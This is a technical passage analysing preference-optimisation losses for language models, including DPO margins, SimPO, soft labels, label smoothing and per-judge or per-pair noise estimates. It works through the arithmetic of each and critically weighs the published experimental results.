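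Chen and colleagues built a version of DPO on this model. They assumed that equally good answers tie half the time, which makes m equal to log 3, or about 1.10. Their loss has a second term for tied pairs, which pulls the gap towards zero and offsets the margin's push to widen it. In translation and summarisation tests, adding tied pairs made ordinary DPO's results worse but not this version's. The ties came from automatic quality scores and a DPO model's reward gaps, so the experiments didn't measure how often people would declare a tie.

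### What a margin does to confidence

Suppose a share q of many judges choose answer 1. The average loss is

−q log σ(g − m) − (1 − q) log σ(−g − m).

Setting its slope to zero gives the condition that the best gap satisfies:

q · σ(m − g) = (1 − q) · σ(m + g).

The left side is the pull from votes for answer 1, and the right side is the pull from votes for answer 2. With m at 0, the condition reduces to the familiar g = log(q/(1 − q)). For other margins, let R stand for q/(1 − q). The condition then becomes a quadratic equation in e^g, with the solution

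e^g = [e^m(R − 1) + √(e^(2m)(R − 1)² + 4R)]/2.

The table shows the resulting gaps. The percentages in brackets are the vote shares that would produce the same gaps without a margin.

| Share choosing answer 1 | Gap, no margin | Gap, m = 1 | Gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 (59%) | 1.55 (83%) |
| 73% | 0.99 | 1.64 (84%) | 3.54 (97%) |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99.4%) |

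If 73% of judges choose answer 1, training with a margin of 1 produces the same gap that training without a margin would produce if 84% chose it. In DPO with β at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of answer 1 by about 13 million, instead of about 21,000 without the margin. The margin increases the gap by the largest proportion when the vote is close. It does not guarantee a minimum gap, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives that as its purpose. With m at 1, a 55% majority produces a gap of only 0.37.

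The tie interpretation doesn't justify the larger gaps, even for judges who really have a threshold of 1. If they declare ties and the project discards them, the remaining votes are more lopsided than the difference in quality warrants, and a 73% share corresponds to a true gap of 0.69. If they instead choose at random whenever the difference is below the threshold, the random votes make the difference look smaller than it is, and the same share corresponds to a true gap of 1.23. Training with the margin loss produces a gap of 1.64 in both cases.

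When a pair has a single label, no finite gap minimizes the loss, with or without a margin. The slope of the loss has size σ(m − g), so adding a margin of m increases the gap at which the slope reaches any given value by exactly m. If training stops once the slope is too small to matter, DPO with a margin of 1 and β at 0.1 ends with a log-ratio gap Δ that is 10 larger than it would be without the margin, which multiplies the odds by a further 22,000.

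### SimPO's constant margin

SimPO defines an answer's reward as β times the average log-probability of its tokens, so its β is not comparable with DPO's. Meng and colleagues suggest a β between 2 and 2.5. With β at 2 and a margin of 1, the reward gap equals the margin when the chosen answer's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's. If both answers are 200 tokens long, the chosen one is then e^100 times as probable as the rejected one.

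*The Alignment Paradox* derives this threshold, the margin divided by β, and argues that pushing towards it makes the model extremely confident whether or not the chosen answer is true. The push continues past the threshold, because the slope of the loss is still half its maximum there and shrinks only gradually afterwards.

Removing the margin lowered SimPO's benchmark scores in two experiments, but by very different amounts. The scores below are win rates in percent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for answer length.

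| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, with margin | AlpacaEval 2, without | Arena-Hard, with margin | Arena-Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after basic instruction training | 21.5 | 16.8 | 16.6 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32.1 | 30.9 | 21.0 | 20.5 |

For the Instruct model, an automatic ranker chose the best and worst of five answers to form each pair. The other model learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by language models. The best margin in these experiments therefore does not show when people would declare a tie.

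Meng and colleagues also found that as they raised the margin, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Tuning the margin for ranking accuracy alone would therefore have set it too high. They suggest that a large margin makes the model's probabilities less well calibrated, which fits the inflated gaps in the calculation above.

### Margins from strength ratings

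Meta tested two sets of margins for Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. From the strongest rating to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often each reward model scored the chosen answer higher on held-out pairs.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
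| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both sets of margins helped most on clearly separated pairs. Meta concluded that the large margins harmed performance on similar answers, but the drop from 54.5% to 54.3% is too small to establish that. Even the average gain of half a point is small. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 batches of labels, so each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are more precise than that because Meta tested all three on the same pairs.

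A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, while a margin mainly changes how much higher that answer scores. Meta found that margins pushed the scores into two clusters, one high and one low, and that larger margins made the split stronger. It warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of scores.

The accuracy figures suggest that the large margins were too large. A reward model that is correct on about 81% of "significantly better" pairs should have a typical reward gap of about 1.4 on them, because σ(1.4) is 0.80. A margin of 3 pushes each gap towards 3 and beyond, where the model's confidence exceeds 95%.

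Another weakness is that the loss sets no upper limit on the difference a weak rating can indicate. With the large margins, "slightly better" means that the judge perceived a difference of more than 1, but a judge who perceived a difference of 5 would have chosen a stronger rating. Statisticians usually handle rating scales with an ordered logit model, in which each rating covers a range of differences. If "slightly better" covers differences from 1 to 2, the loss on that label is lowest at a gap of 1.5 and rises beyond it. Under this model, only the strongest rating would push the gap up without limit.

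*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3's reward model training because it helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta also removed pairs with similar answers before training.

Amini and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity, while their version with margins cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, ordinary DPO came closer to the margin version.

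Their formula suggests that part of the benefit comes from discounting weak preferences. In an experiment on film reviews, they set the margin to the logarithm of the difference between two rewards from a sentiment classifier. The rewards for two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so the margin for such a pair is always negative. A difference of 0.1 gives a margin of −2.3, which reduces the label's initial weight from 0.50 to 0.09. A negative margin can't be interpreted in terms of ties, because the two choice probabilities would add up to more than 1. In practice, it works like a soft version of filtering out close pairs.

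The evidence from human scores is weaker. Amini and colleagues trained summarisation models on pairs that people had scored on a seven-point scale, then had GPT-4 compare the summaries on 100 prompts. At five sampling temperatures, the version with margins beat ordinary DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors above 50%, and one such result in five comparisons is weak evidence that margins help.

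Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 rate the strength of preferences in Anthropic's early data on a four-level scale. Using these ratings as margins raised test accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%. They also propose a margin that needs no ratings. It equals the average reward gap in the current training batch and applies only to pairs below that average. This margin rises as the model becomes more confident, so it doesn't reflect a belief about judges. Pairs with flipped labels are likely to fall below the average, where the margin increases their weight. If the model scores the rejected answer 1 point higher and the batch average is 2, the pair's weight rises from 0.73 to 0.95.

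### Adaptive margins with soft labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated preference strength from existing labels. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the answer the annotator had rejected received the higher average reward.

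On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54% of pairs with averages near zero, and only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. The averages therefore help identify doubtful labels, at least by GPT-4's standard.

The researchers then used each pair's average as its margin. On the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, margins alone helped only slightly because the gaps were already large. Soft labels, made by label smoothing, helped more, and combining the two worked particularly well.

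A short calculation suggests why. With smoothing at ε and a margin inside the predicted probability, the loss on a single label is lowest when

g = m + log((1 − ε)/ε).

Smoothing alone gives every pair the same target gap, 2.2 when ε is 0.1, while a margin alone gives no finite target. With both, the target is 5.2 for a pair with a margin of 3 and 2.2 for a pair with no margin, so the model can learn that some differences are larger without widening any gap indefinitely.

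Margins did not protect against wrong labels. On the full dataset, the model with margins alone fitted the noise much as the ordinary reward model did, and its accuracy on the original validation set peaked around 4,500 steps before declining. When Wang and colleagues used the two models for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the trained language models moved rapidly and erratically away from the reference model late in training. Flipping or smoothing the suspect labels made reinforcement learning much steadier. The paper's printed formula puts the margin outside the sigmoid and its logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone copying the method should check the code.

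### Asking which preference is stronger

Rating scales have the drawback that one judge's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace the rating with a comparison. The annotator sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. If it is A over B, the loss is

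−log σ((r_A − r_B) − (r_C − r_D)),

so the gap of the weaker preference serves as the margin for the stronger one. Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number. Otherwise, it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. For stability, the researchers also limit this gap to between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

Before that limit, the probability that the first preference is stronger and the probability that the second is stronger add up to 1. The loss therefore implies no hidden ties, and its margin comes from a judgment someone actually made.

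The researchers applied the method to DPO and trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. In one experiment, they derived the strength comparisons from the dataset's scores. In another, they used only 5,000 preferences and asked GPT-4.1 which preferences were stronger. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the results higher than those of ordinary DPO.

| Source of the margin | Full dataset | 5,000 preferences |
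|---|---|---|
| Constant margin of 1 | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Difference between scores | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Comparisons of randomly paired preferences | 62.4% | 62.2% |

The uncertainty on these figures is between 0.3 and 1.8 points, so the lead over score differences is clear only with 5,000 preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, the same small-data models scored 11.1% and 10.4%, each with an uncertainty of more than a point. The constant margin changed little except the win rate. On the full dataset, it matched ordinary DPO in both accuracy (71.2%) and AlpacaEval 2 score (11.7%).

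When the researchers replaced the strength comparisons with coin tosses, win rates fell, so the comparisons contributed. A variant that paired every preference with weaker ones reached 80% accuracy on held-out pairs but did slightly better with coin tosses. That gain probably came from how the variant chose its pairs rather than from information about strength.

All the strength judgments came from language models. People might find the task harder, because comparing two preferences means reading four answers, often to two different prompts. Chittepu and colleagues say that earlier research on the reliability of comparisons motivated their design but is not evidence of how annotators would behave.

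### Whether strength ratings justify a margin

A binary label discards the strength of a judge's preference, which helps predict whether another judge will agree. In HelpSteer3, a hidden judge was more likely to agree with a strong preference than a weak one. Llama 2's reward model was also correct on about 80% of the choices with the strongest ratings, but on little more than half of those with the weakest.

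The same evidence is a reason not to use a constant margin. Someone who calls an answer slightly better may choose the other one next week, yet under a constant margin the choice counts as proof of a substantial difference. The repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 59% for slight preferences and 74% for strong ones, correspond to reward gaps of about 0.35 and 1.04. Even the upper end of the interval for strong preferences, 84%, corresponds to a gap of 1.7, well below the margin of 3 that Meta tried for its strongest rating.

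The strength of a preference can also affect the loss without a margin. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, which is equivalent to showing strong preferences more often. They found that this worked better than a margin. When a pair has many labels of equal strength, this weighting doesn't change the fitted gap. Chittepu and colleagues found that weighting gave slightly better accuracy than margins from scores but a lower win rate, 53.7% compared with 61.3% for the margins.

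*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead trains a reward model to predict a probability for each possible rating of an answer. The probability of choosing an answer is the probability that its rating is strictly higher than the other's. Equal ratings are therefore ties, as in models with a tie constant, but here their frequency depends on the predicted ratings. Adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to the training data changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes, another sign that information about strength brings modest gains in accuracy.

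A project that still wants graded margins can base them on how often judges agree instead of on rating points. Suppose second judges confirm 80% of "much better" choices and 60% of "slightly better" ones. The corresponding reward gaps are 1.39 and 0.41, so the two margins should differ by about 1. The project also needs some label smoothing, because with single labels a margin alone does not limit how large either gap can grow.

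## Replacing one global setting with an estimate for each pair or judge

A single flip rate ε implies that judges err as often on an obvious pair as on a close one, and that careless judges err as often as careful ones. A single DPO coefficient β implies the same amount of noise on every pair. A project can relax these assumptions if it has several votes per pair, knows which judge gave each label, or has another model's assessment of each pair. With only one anonymous vote per pair, it has to rely on the predictions of the model being trained.

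### Several votes per pair

If four of five judges choose answer 1, the observed vote share q̂ is 0.8, and training can use it as the target:

−q̂ log u − (1 − q̂) log(1 − u),

where u is σ(βΔ), the model's predicted probability for answer 1. This is the label-smoothing loss with 1 − q̂ in place of a fixed ε, and it is lowest when u equals q̂. Researchers call such a target a soft label. The loss is also the average of the plain DPO loss over the five votes, so training on each vote separately has the same optimum. Replacing the votes with a majority label, by contrast, turns a 4–1 split into a unanimous verdict.

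Small samples still exaggerate agreement. A simple correction adds one imaginary vote for each answer, which turns a 3–0 result into a target of 0.8 (4/5) and a 30–0 result into 0.97 (31/32).

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many votes a soft label needs. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the dataset had 100 labels for each of 3,113 items. Ten labels per item gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the distribution of human answers. Learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50 labels per item. These items have three possible labels and aren't preference pairs, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

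The study also tested whether label smoothing could replace the extra votes. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, but only 0.45 to 0.49 at five levels of smoothing, no better than with majority labels. The heaviest smoothing matched people slightly better than soft labels did on the most ambiguous third of items, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice as large. A constant ε softens the labels of clear and ambiguous items equally, so it can't indicate which items are ambiguous.

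Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use the soft label differently. Their loss, GDPO, is

−log σ(β(2q̂ − 1)Δ),

where answer 1 is the one with the larger share. The factor 2q̂ − 1 is 0.9 for a share of 95%, 0.1 for 55% and 0 for an even split. An evenly split pair therefore has no effect on training, whereas the vote-share target would pull Δ towards zero.

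The researchers trained a small language model, PaLM 2-XS, to write plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. The table shows the percentage of the time its plans beat those of the larger PaLM 2-L after the researchers reversed some of the training labels. In this experiment, cDPO (DPO with label smoothing) uses the soft label as its target.

| Loss | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
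| DPO, binary labels | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| cDPO, soft labels | 76.0 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| GDPO, soft labels | 85.5 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 81.1 |

GDPO scored highest at every noise level, but it lost 4.4 points between the first column of the table and the last, while DPO lost 3.6. The table therefore doesn't show that GDPO is less sensitive to flips, although Furuta and colleagues conclude that it mitigates the noise. Each figure comes from a single training run and 861 test prompts, which gives a standard error of more than a point.

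The low scores for cDPO need not mean that vote shares are poor targets. In a separate test, cDPO was on average the best of the three losses at predicting which of two plans the labeller preferred. It stops widening the gap Δ once the model's prediction matches the soft label, while the other two losses have no stopping point. A model's win rate improves as it moves further towards the labeller's favourite answers, not as it more accurately predicts how many judges would dissent.

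The soft labels in this study came from the probabilities PaLM 2-L gave to "(1)" and "(2)" when asked which answer was better, rather than from human votes. PaLM 2-L also judged the results. Its judgments matched people's on 81% of a sample of plans. The researchers created new pairs for the summarisation and chat datasets, because PaLM 2-L's probabilities for most of the original pairs were close to either certainty or an even split. On the original pairs, GDPO's gains were generally smaller. For helpfulness, its lead over DPO fell from 2.7 points to 1.8.

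### One vote per pair

With one vote, q is unknown, but it is useful to ask how much smoothing would be best if it were known. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, compare the update from one smoothed label with the update from averaging over all judges. Smoothing by ε gives a target of 1 − ε after a vote for answer 1 and ε after a vote for answer 2. The correct target is q, so the expected squared error is

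q(1 − ε − q)² + (1 − q)(ε − q)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives ε = 2q(1 − q). This is the probability that two judges disagree about the pair.

A stricter criterion scores smoothing only by how often the update is exactly right. The best smoothing is then min(q, 1 − q), the share of judges in the minority, because every vote for the majority's answer produces a target of exactly q. The table compares the two values for a pair with q = 0.8.

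| Smoothing ε | Target after a vote for answer 1 | Target after a vote for answer 2 | Mean squared error | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| 0.20, or min(q, 1 − q) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.68 |
| 0.32, or 2q(1 − q) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.058 | 0.61 |

The average of 2q(1 − q) over all pairs is the disagreement rate, 1 − A. This is also the best amount of smoothing for a model that memorises single labels, because both calculations treat each label in isolation. When similar pairs have many labels, smoothing does harm because it leaves the average target too close to 50%, as the last column shows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend to larger batches of labels.

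Their method, confidence-aware label smoothing, estimates the minority share from the model's own forecasts. It groups pairs by how confident the forecasts were, then counts how often the recorded label contradicted the forecast in each group. Suppose a group contains 500 past pairs and the label contradicted the forecast on 200. A starting value of 0.1 with the weight of 100 pairs adds 100 imaginary pairs, 10 of them contradictions, so the smoothing for that group becomes 210/600, or 0.35. Training already produces the forecasts, so the method needs no extra model runs.

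Huang and colleagues prove that, even with perfect estimates, the prediction for the majority's answer converges to the probability that two judges agree, 1 − 2q(1 − q), rather than to the majority's vote share, q. When q is 0.8, the prediction converges to 0.68. The estimates also depend on making each forecast before the model has trained on that label. On a second pass through the data, the model's forecasts contradict memorised labels less often, so the smoothing tends to weaken just as overfitting becomes more likely.

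In simulations with known choice probabilities, smoothing by the minority share gave a lower average test loss than smoothing by 2q(1 − q) or no smoothing. The researchers then trained language models with 7 billion and 15 billion parameters, and the results beat those of DPO with constant smoothing in evaluations by both GPT-4 and a reward model. The reward model's scores estimated ratings in UltraFeedback, which also supplied some of the training data.

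Another approach is to predict which labels are likely to be flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces FA-DPO, which uses the mixture loss but gives each pair its own ε. A logistic regression calculates ε from six numbers: the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities, and implied rewards. Swapping the two answers therefore leaves ε unchanged. Long or improbable text may be harder to judge, and such pairs can receive a higher ε.

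Training alternates between updating the language model and fitting this regression. When ε is below 0.5, each label still pushes the model towards the recorded choice, but less strongly than in DPO. At 0.5 the label has no effect, and above 0.5 it pushes the model towards the rejected answer.

The labels alone can't determine whether a reversal is justified. Suppose 74% of the labels on some kind of pair favour answer 1. A true preference of 0.9 for answer 1 with a flip rate of 0.2 would produce that figure, but so would a true preference of 0.1 with a flip rate of 0.8. FA-DPO's starting point and the limited form of its regression determine which explanation it reaches. The regression's warm-up period before the alternating updates therefore matters. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, skipping it lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

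The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs on which the model's implied reward favours the chosen answer. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the model's answers beat those from before preference training.

| Added flips | Accuracy: DPO | cDPO | FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | cDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
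| 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 69.8 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 66.9 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 69.8 |

Adding flips barely lowered FA-DPO's accuracy, and on Mistral-7B with 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 59%, compared with 35% for DPO and 45% for the best alternative. But the simulation suits the method. Xu and colleagues used a logistic model on the same kinds of features to choose which labels to flip, flipping a label whenever the model's output reached 0.8. A pair's features therefore determined whether its label was wrong, which made the errors unusually easy to learn and reverse. FA-DPO was restricted to the length features in these runs, however, so it lacked some of the information used to choose the flips. With no added flips, leaving only whatever errors the dataset already contained, FA-DPO improved accuracy but not the win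 rate.

### Labels from known judges

If a dataset records who gave each label, researchers can estimate a separate flip rate for each judge. The classic method is the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true answer and that each judge has their own error rate. Neither is known, so the method alternates between estimating the true answers, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and re-estimating each judge's reliability from how often they gave those answers. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general procedure for fitting models with hidden variables.

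Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt the idea to language models. Dawid and Skene's method compares judges who labelled the same items, whereas RE-PO compares each judge with the model in training and so can work with one label per pair. Let u now be the model's probability for the recorded choice. The expectation step applies Bayes' rule to find the probability w that the label is correct:

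w = (1 − ε)u/[(1 − ε)u + ε(1 − u)],

where ε is that judge's current flip rate. The maximisation step then trains the model towards w instead of 1, and sets the judge's new flip rate to the average of 1 − w over their labels.

Suppose a judge has given four labels and ε starts at 0.1, the value the researchers used. The size of each update is w − u, compared with 1 − u in DPO.

| Model's probability for the recorded choice, u | Probability that the label is correct, w | Update in RE-PO | Update in DPO |
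|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 95.5% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The average of w is 0.84, so the judge's flip rate rises from 0.10 to 0.16. In practice, RE-PO updates the rate after each small batch and moves it only a tenth of the way, to about 0.106. The flip rate affects w most for labels that the model contradicts. For the label in the last row, w would be 0.92 if the judge's flip rate were 0.01 and 0.14 if it were 0.4.

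The update is the same as under the mixture loss with a flip rate for each judge. If a judge's flip rate is below 0.5, w is always larger than u, so even a very doubtful label pushes the model slightly towards the recorded choice. Cao and colleagues write that a doubtful label reverses the direction of training, but this happens only if the judge's flip rate exceeds 0.5.

The RE-PO paper tested its method on MultiPref, whose training data identify 227 annotators. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% with DPO to 31.8% with RE-PO for Mistral-7B, and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. A different judging model gave similar gains. The experiment didn't include a version with one shared flip rate, so it can't show how much of the gain came from distinguishing between judges.

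Other results in the RE-PO paper suggest that much of the method's gain may not have come from estimating each judge's reliability separately. The UltraFeedback datasets don't identify annotators, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one judge, which amounts to learning a single global ε. RE-PO still beat DPO by 7.0 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Llama, compared with 3.0 and 4.4 on MultiPref, which does identify annotators. The 7.0-point gain came from the best settings they tried, where RE-PO scored 35.5% and DPO 28.5%. With other starting flip rates, RE-PO scored about 31%. Plain label smoothing beat RE-PO in a few comparisons, including both win rates for one alternative to DPO on Mistral.

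Huang, Zong and colleagues present a related method, RGPO, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026). It estimates annotators' reliability, infers an underlying correct label for each pair, and gives more influence to pairs on which annotators agree. They report less inconsistency in the training data and better results on alignment benchmarks than with widely used methods.

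### Another model's assessment of each pair

A project without extra votes or judge identities can ask other language models how clear each preference is. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, had three models rate the size of the quality difference in each UltraFeedback pair, and their confidence that the recorded preference was justified, both from 0 to 1. They convert these ratings into a separate β for each pair:

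β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence.

A serious factual error rated 0.9 for both size and confidence gets a β of 0.25. A small difference in style, rated 0.2 for size and 0.5 for confidence, gets 0.057. The default version prompts each model in three different ways, takes the median of its three answers, and averages these medians across the models. This requires about 540,000 ratings for 59,960 pairs.

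The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The random version draws each pair's β uniformly between 0.03 and 0.3.

| Model | Best single β | Random β per pair | Default ratings | Best version of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | – | – | 31.23 |

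The default ratings beat random values on all three models that have both results, so the ratings appear to contain useful information. But they never beat a single β chosen from three candidates. The best version of the ratings beat that β on two of the four models, but it had the advantage of a wider search, in which the researchers tried at least nine combinations of rating model and prompt and picked the one that scored best on the same benchmark.

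He and colleagues give clear pairs a larger β so that these pairs count for more. This works at the start of training, but with many labels and long training the effect reverses, because the fitted gap is proportional to 1/β. For the same vote share, a pair with a β of 0.03 would then move the model ten times as far as one with a β of 0.3. The researchers also prove that a separate β for each pair isn't equivalent to multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed weight. A fixed weight would be safer for a long run because it leaves the fitted gap unchanged. GDPO has the same drawback as a separate β, since its factor 2q̂ − 1 also multiplies β inside the sigmoid.

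### When the estimates reinforce a mistake

RE-PO and FA-DPO use the model's predictions to estimate which labels are reliable, then use those estimates to train the model. Like the mixture loss with a fixed ε, they can discount labels that would correct the model. RE-PO can also discount all the other labels from the same judge.

Suppose a judge assesses accuracy perfectly and prefers short answers, while the model in training favours long ones. Accuracy decides the judge's choice in half of the pairs, and the model assigns those choices a probability of 90%. Length decides the other half, and the model assigns those choices 10%. If the model's predictions stay fixed, RE-PO's successive estimates of the judge's flip rate are 0.10, 0.26, 0.40 and 0.46, approaching 0.5. At 0.5, w equals u and the update is zero, so the judge's labels have no effect on training, even for the accuracy pairs,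 where they are always right.

If longer answers really are worse, the method has preserved the model's error. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make RE-PO treat incorrect labels as reliable. But they saw no such failure when starting from models that already follow instructions well, and RE-PO's estimates closely tracked the true error rates when they added artificial noise. This evidence is reassuring about careless judges, but the added noise was unrelated to a judge's tastes, so the test doesn't cover a judge who disagrees with the model consistently and for a reason.

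If both lengths are reasonable, the method wrongly treats a minority taste as incompetence. This problem comes from assuming one true answer per item, as RE-PO, RGPO and the Dawid-Skene model all do, and doesn't depend on the language model. It can easily arise in safety ratings, because people differ in what they consider harmful. DICES-990, a safety dataset that Kohli also used, has about 70 raters per item. Suppose 49 of them call an answer safe, 21 call it unsafe, and the Dawid-Skene model gives everyone a flip rate of 0.2. Each vote in the majority's lead of 28 multiplies the odds by 4, so the model puts the odds that the answer is safe at 4²⁸ to 1, or about 70 million billion to 1. It treats the 21 dissenting votes, 30% of the total, as independent mistakes. If the same people dissent on many items, their estimated flip rates rise and their votes count for even less. Using the vote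 share as the target would instead give 0.7 for the same ratings.

The results on MultiPref could reflect either noisy annotators or annotators with different preferences. RE-PO assigned low reliability to a minority of the dataset's annotators regardless of the initial flip rate, and Cao and colleagues describe them as noisy. But Zhang and colleagues found that length, formatting and taste were common causes of disagreement in the same dataset, so some annotators with low scores may simply have liked shorter answers.

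Some labels are plainly wrong, though. In one UltraFeedback example, the prompt asked for a single number. The chosen answer gave the right number and then invented a long series of more questions and answers, while the rejected one added only a brief explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% probability that this label was correct.

A project should ask its lowest-scoring judges to relabel some pairs before it discounts their votes, because the repeated answers can show whether a judge is careless or has a settled taste. It can also estimate reliability separately for accuracy, style and safety, so that an unusual taste in one area doesn't reduce a judge's influence in the others.

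### When one global setting is good enough

A single flip rate can be accurate even when judges differ. Suppose half the judges have a flip rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.2. If pairs are assigned to them at random, their labels have the same distribution as labels from one judge with a flip rate of 0.15. Cao and colleagues use this argument to justify their single virtual judge. The argument fails when assignment isn't random, for example when experts label the medical questions and crowdworkers label everything else. Each group then needs its own setting.

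Even with random assignment, a shared setting wastes some information because it gives reliable and unreliable judges equal weight. On close pairs, the fraction of labels wasted is 1 − (E[1 − 2ε])² / E[(1 − 2ε)²], where ε is a judge's flip rate and E is the average over judges. If half the judges have a flip rate of 0.1 and half 0.2, the waste is only 2%. It rises to 13% for rates of 0.05 and 0.3, and to 39% for 0.05 and 0.45. Separate estimates are therefore worth making mainly when some judges are close to guessing.

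A simple test can identify those judges without expectation-maximisation. Each judge compares 20 pairs that have an obvious winner and must get at least 17 right. Someone who guesses will pass about once in 800 attempts, while a judge who errs on 5% of such pairs will pass 98% of the time. The correct answers should depend on facts or explicit instructions, so that no judge fails because of a difference in taste.

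The case for a global setting over per-pair estimates is strongest when each pair has one label and nobody has added artificial noise. Under those conditions, FA-DPO didn't improve the win rate, and the default version of SP²DPO did slightly worse than a single tuned β. Projects that already have several votes per pair can instead train on every vote, at no extra labelling cost and without estimating anyone's reliability.

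## Checking a training setup and the model it produces

An audit compares what a loss assumes about judges with what the project has measured about them. Part of the audit is arithmetic that anyone can do before training, but the rest needs a trained model and a few hundred pairs with many votes each.

### Five losses and one agreement rate

Suppose a project gives 400 pairs to a second judge, who agrees with the first on 292 of them, or 73%. If all pairs are equally difficult, about 84% of judges would choose the better answer in each pair. The 95% interval for agreement runs from 69% to 77%, which puts that share between 81% and 87%.

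The table shows what five losses would fit with many labels on such a pair, with β at 0.1.

| Loss | Fitted probability | Log-ratio gap Δ | What the loss assumes about judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.84 | 16.6 | They dissent only because the answers are close in quality |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.77 | 12.2 | They agree less than their votes suggest |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.925 | 25.1 | A tenth of their labels are random reversals |
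| DPO with a margin of 1 | 0.92 | 24.8 | They choose an answer only if it seems better by more than 1 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.16 | 1 | no limit | They dissent only by mistake |

The measurement supports DPO's 0.84 as a forecast of how judges will vote, but it doesn't show why 16% of them dissent. It is equally compatible with rDPO at an ε of 0.1, because judges who prefer the better answer 92.5% of the time, and whose labels flip 10% of the time, also produce an 84% vote share. Pairs with an obvious winner can separate the two explanations. If judges get 10% of those pairs wrong, the rDPO setting is right, and if they get almost none wrong, DPO is right.

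Setting ε to 0.16 in rDPO is circular because the formula that converts 73% agreement into 0.16 already assumes that each pair has one right answer and that every dissenting vote is a mistake. The trained model's certainty follows from that assumption. Asking judges about the same pairs again, once they have forgotten their first answers, can refute it. If they contradict themselves on clearly fewer than 27% of pairs, some of the disagreement between judges is a stable difference in taste.

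For cDPO, the fitted value of 0.77 is below the measured range of 0.81 to 0.87. Label smoothing makes sense only if the model memorises individual labels, and in that case ε should be the disagreement rate, 0.27, not 0.1.

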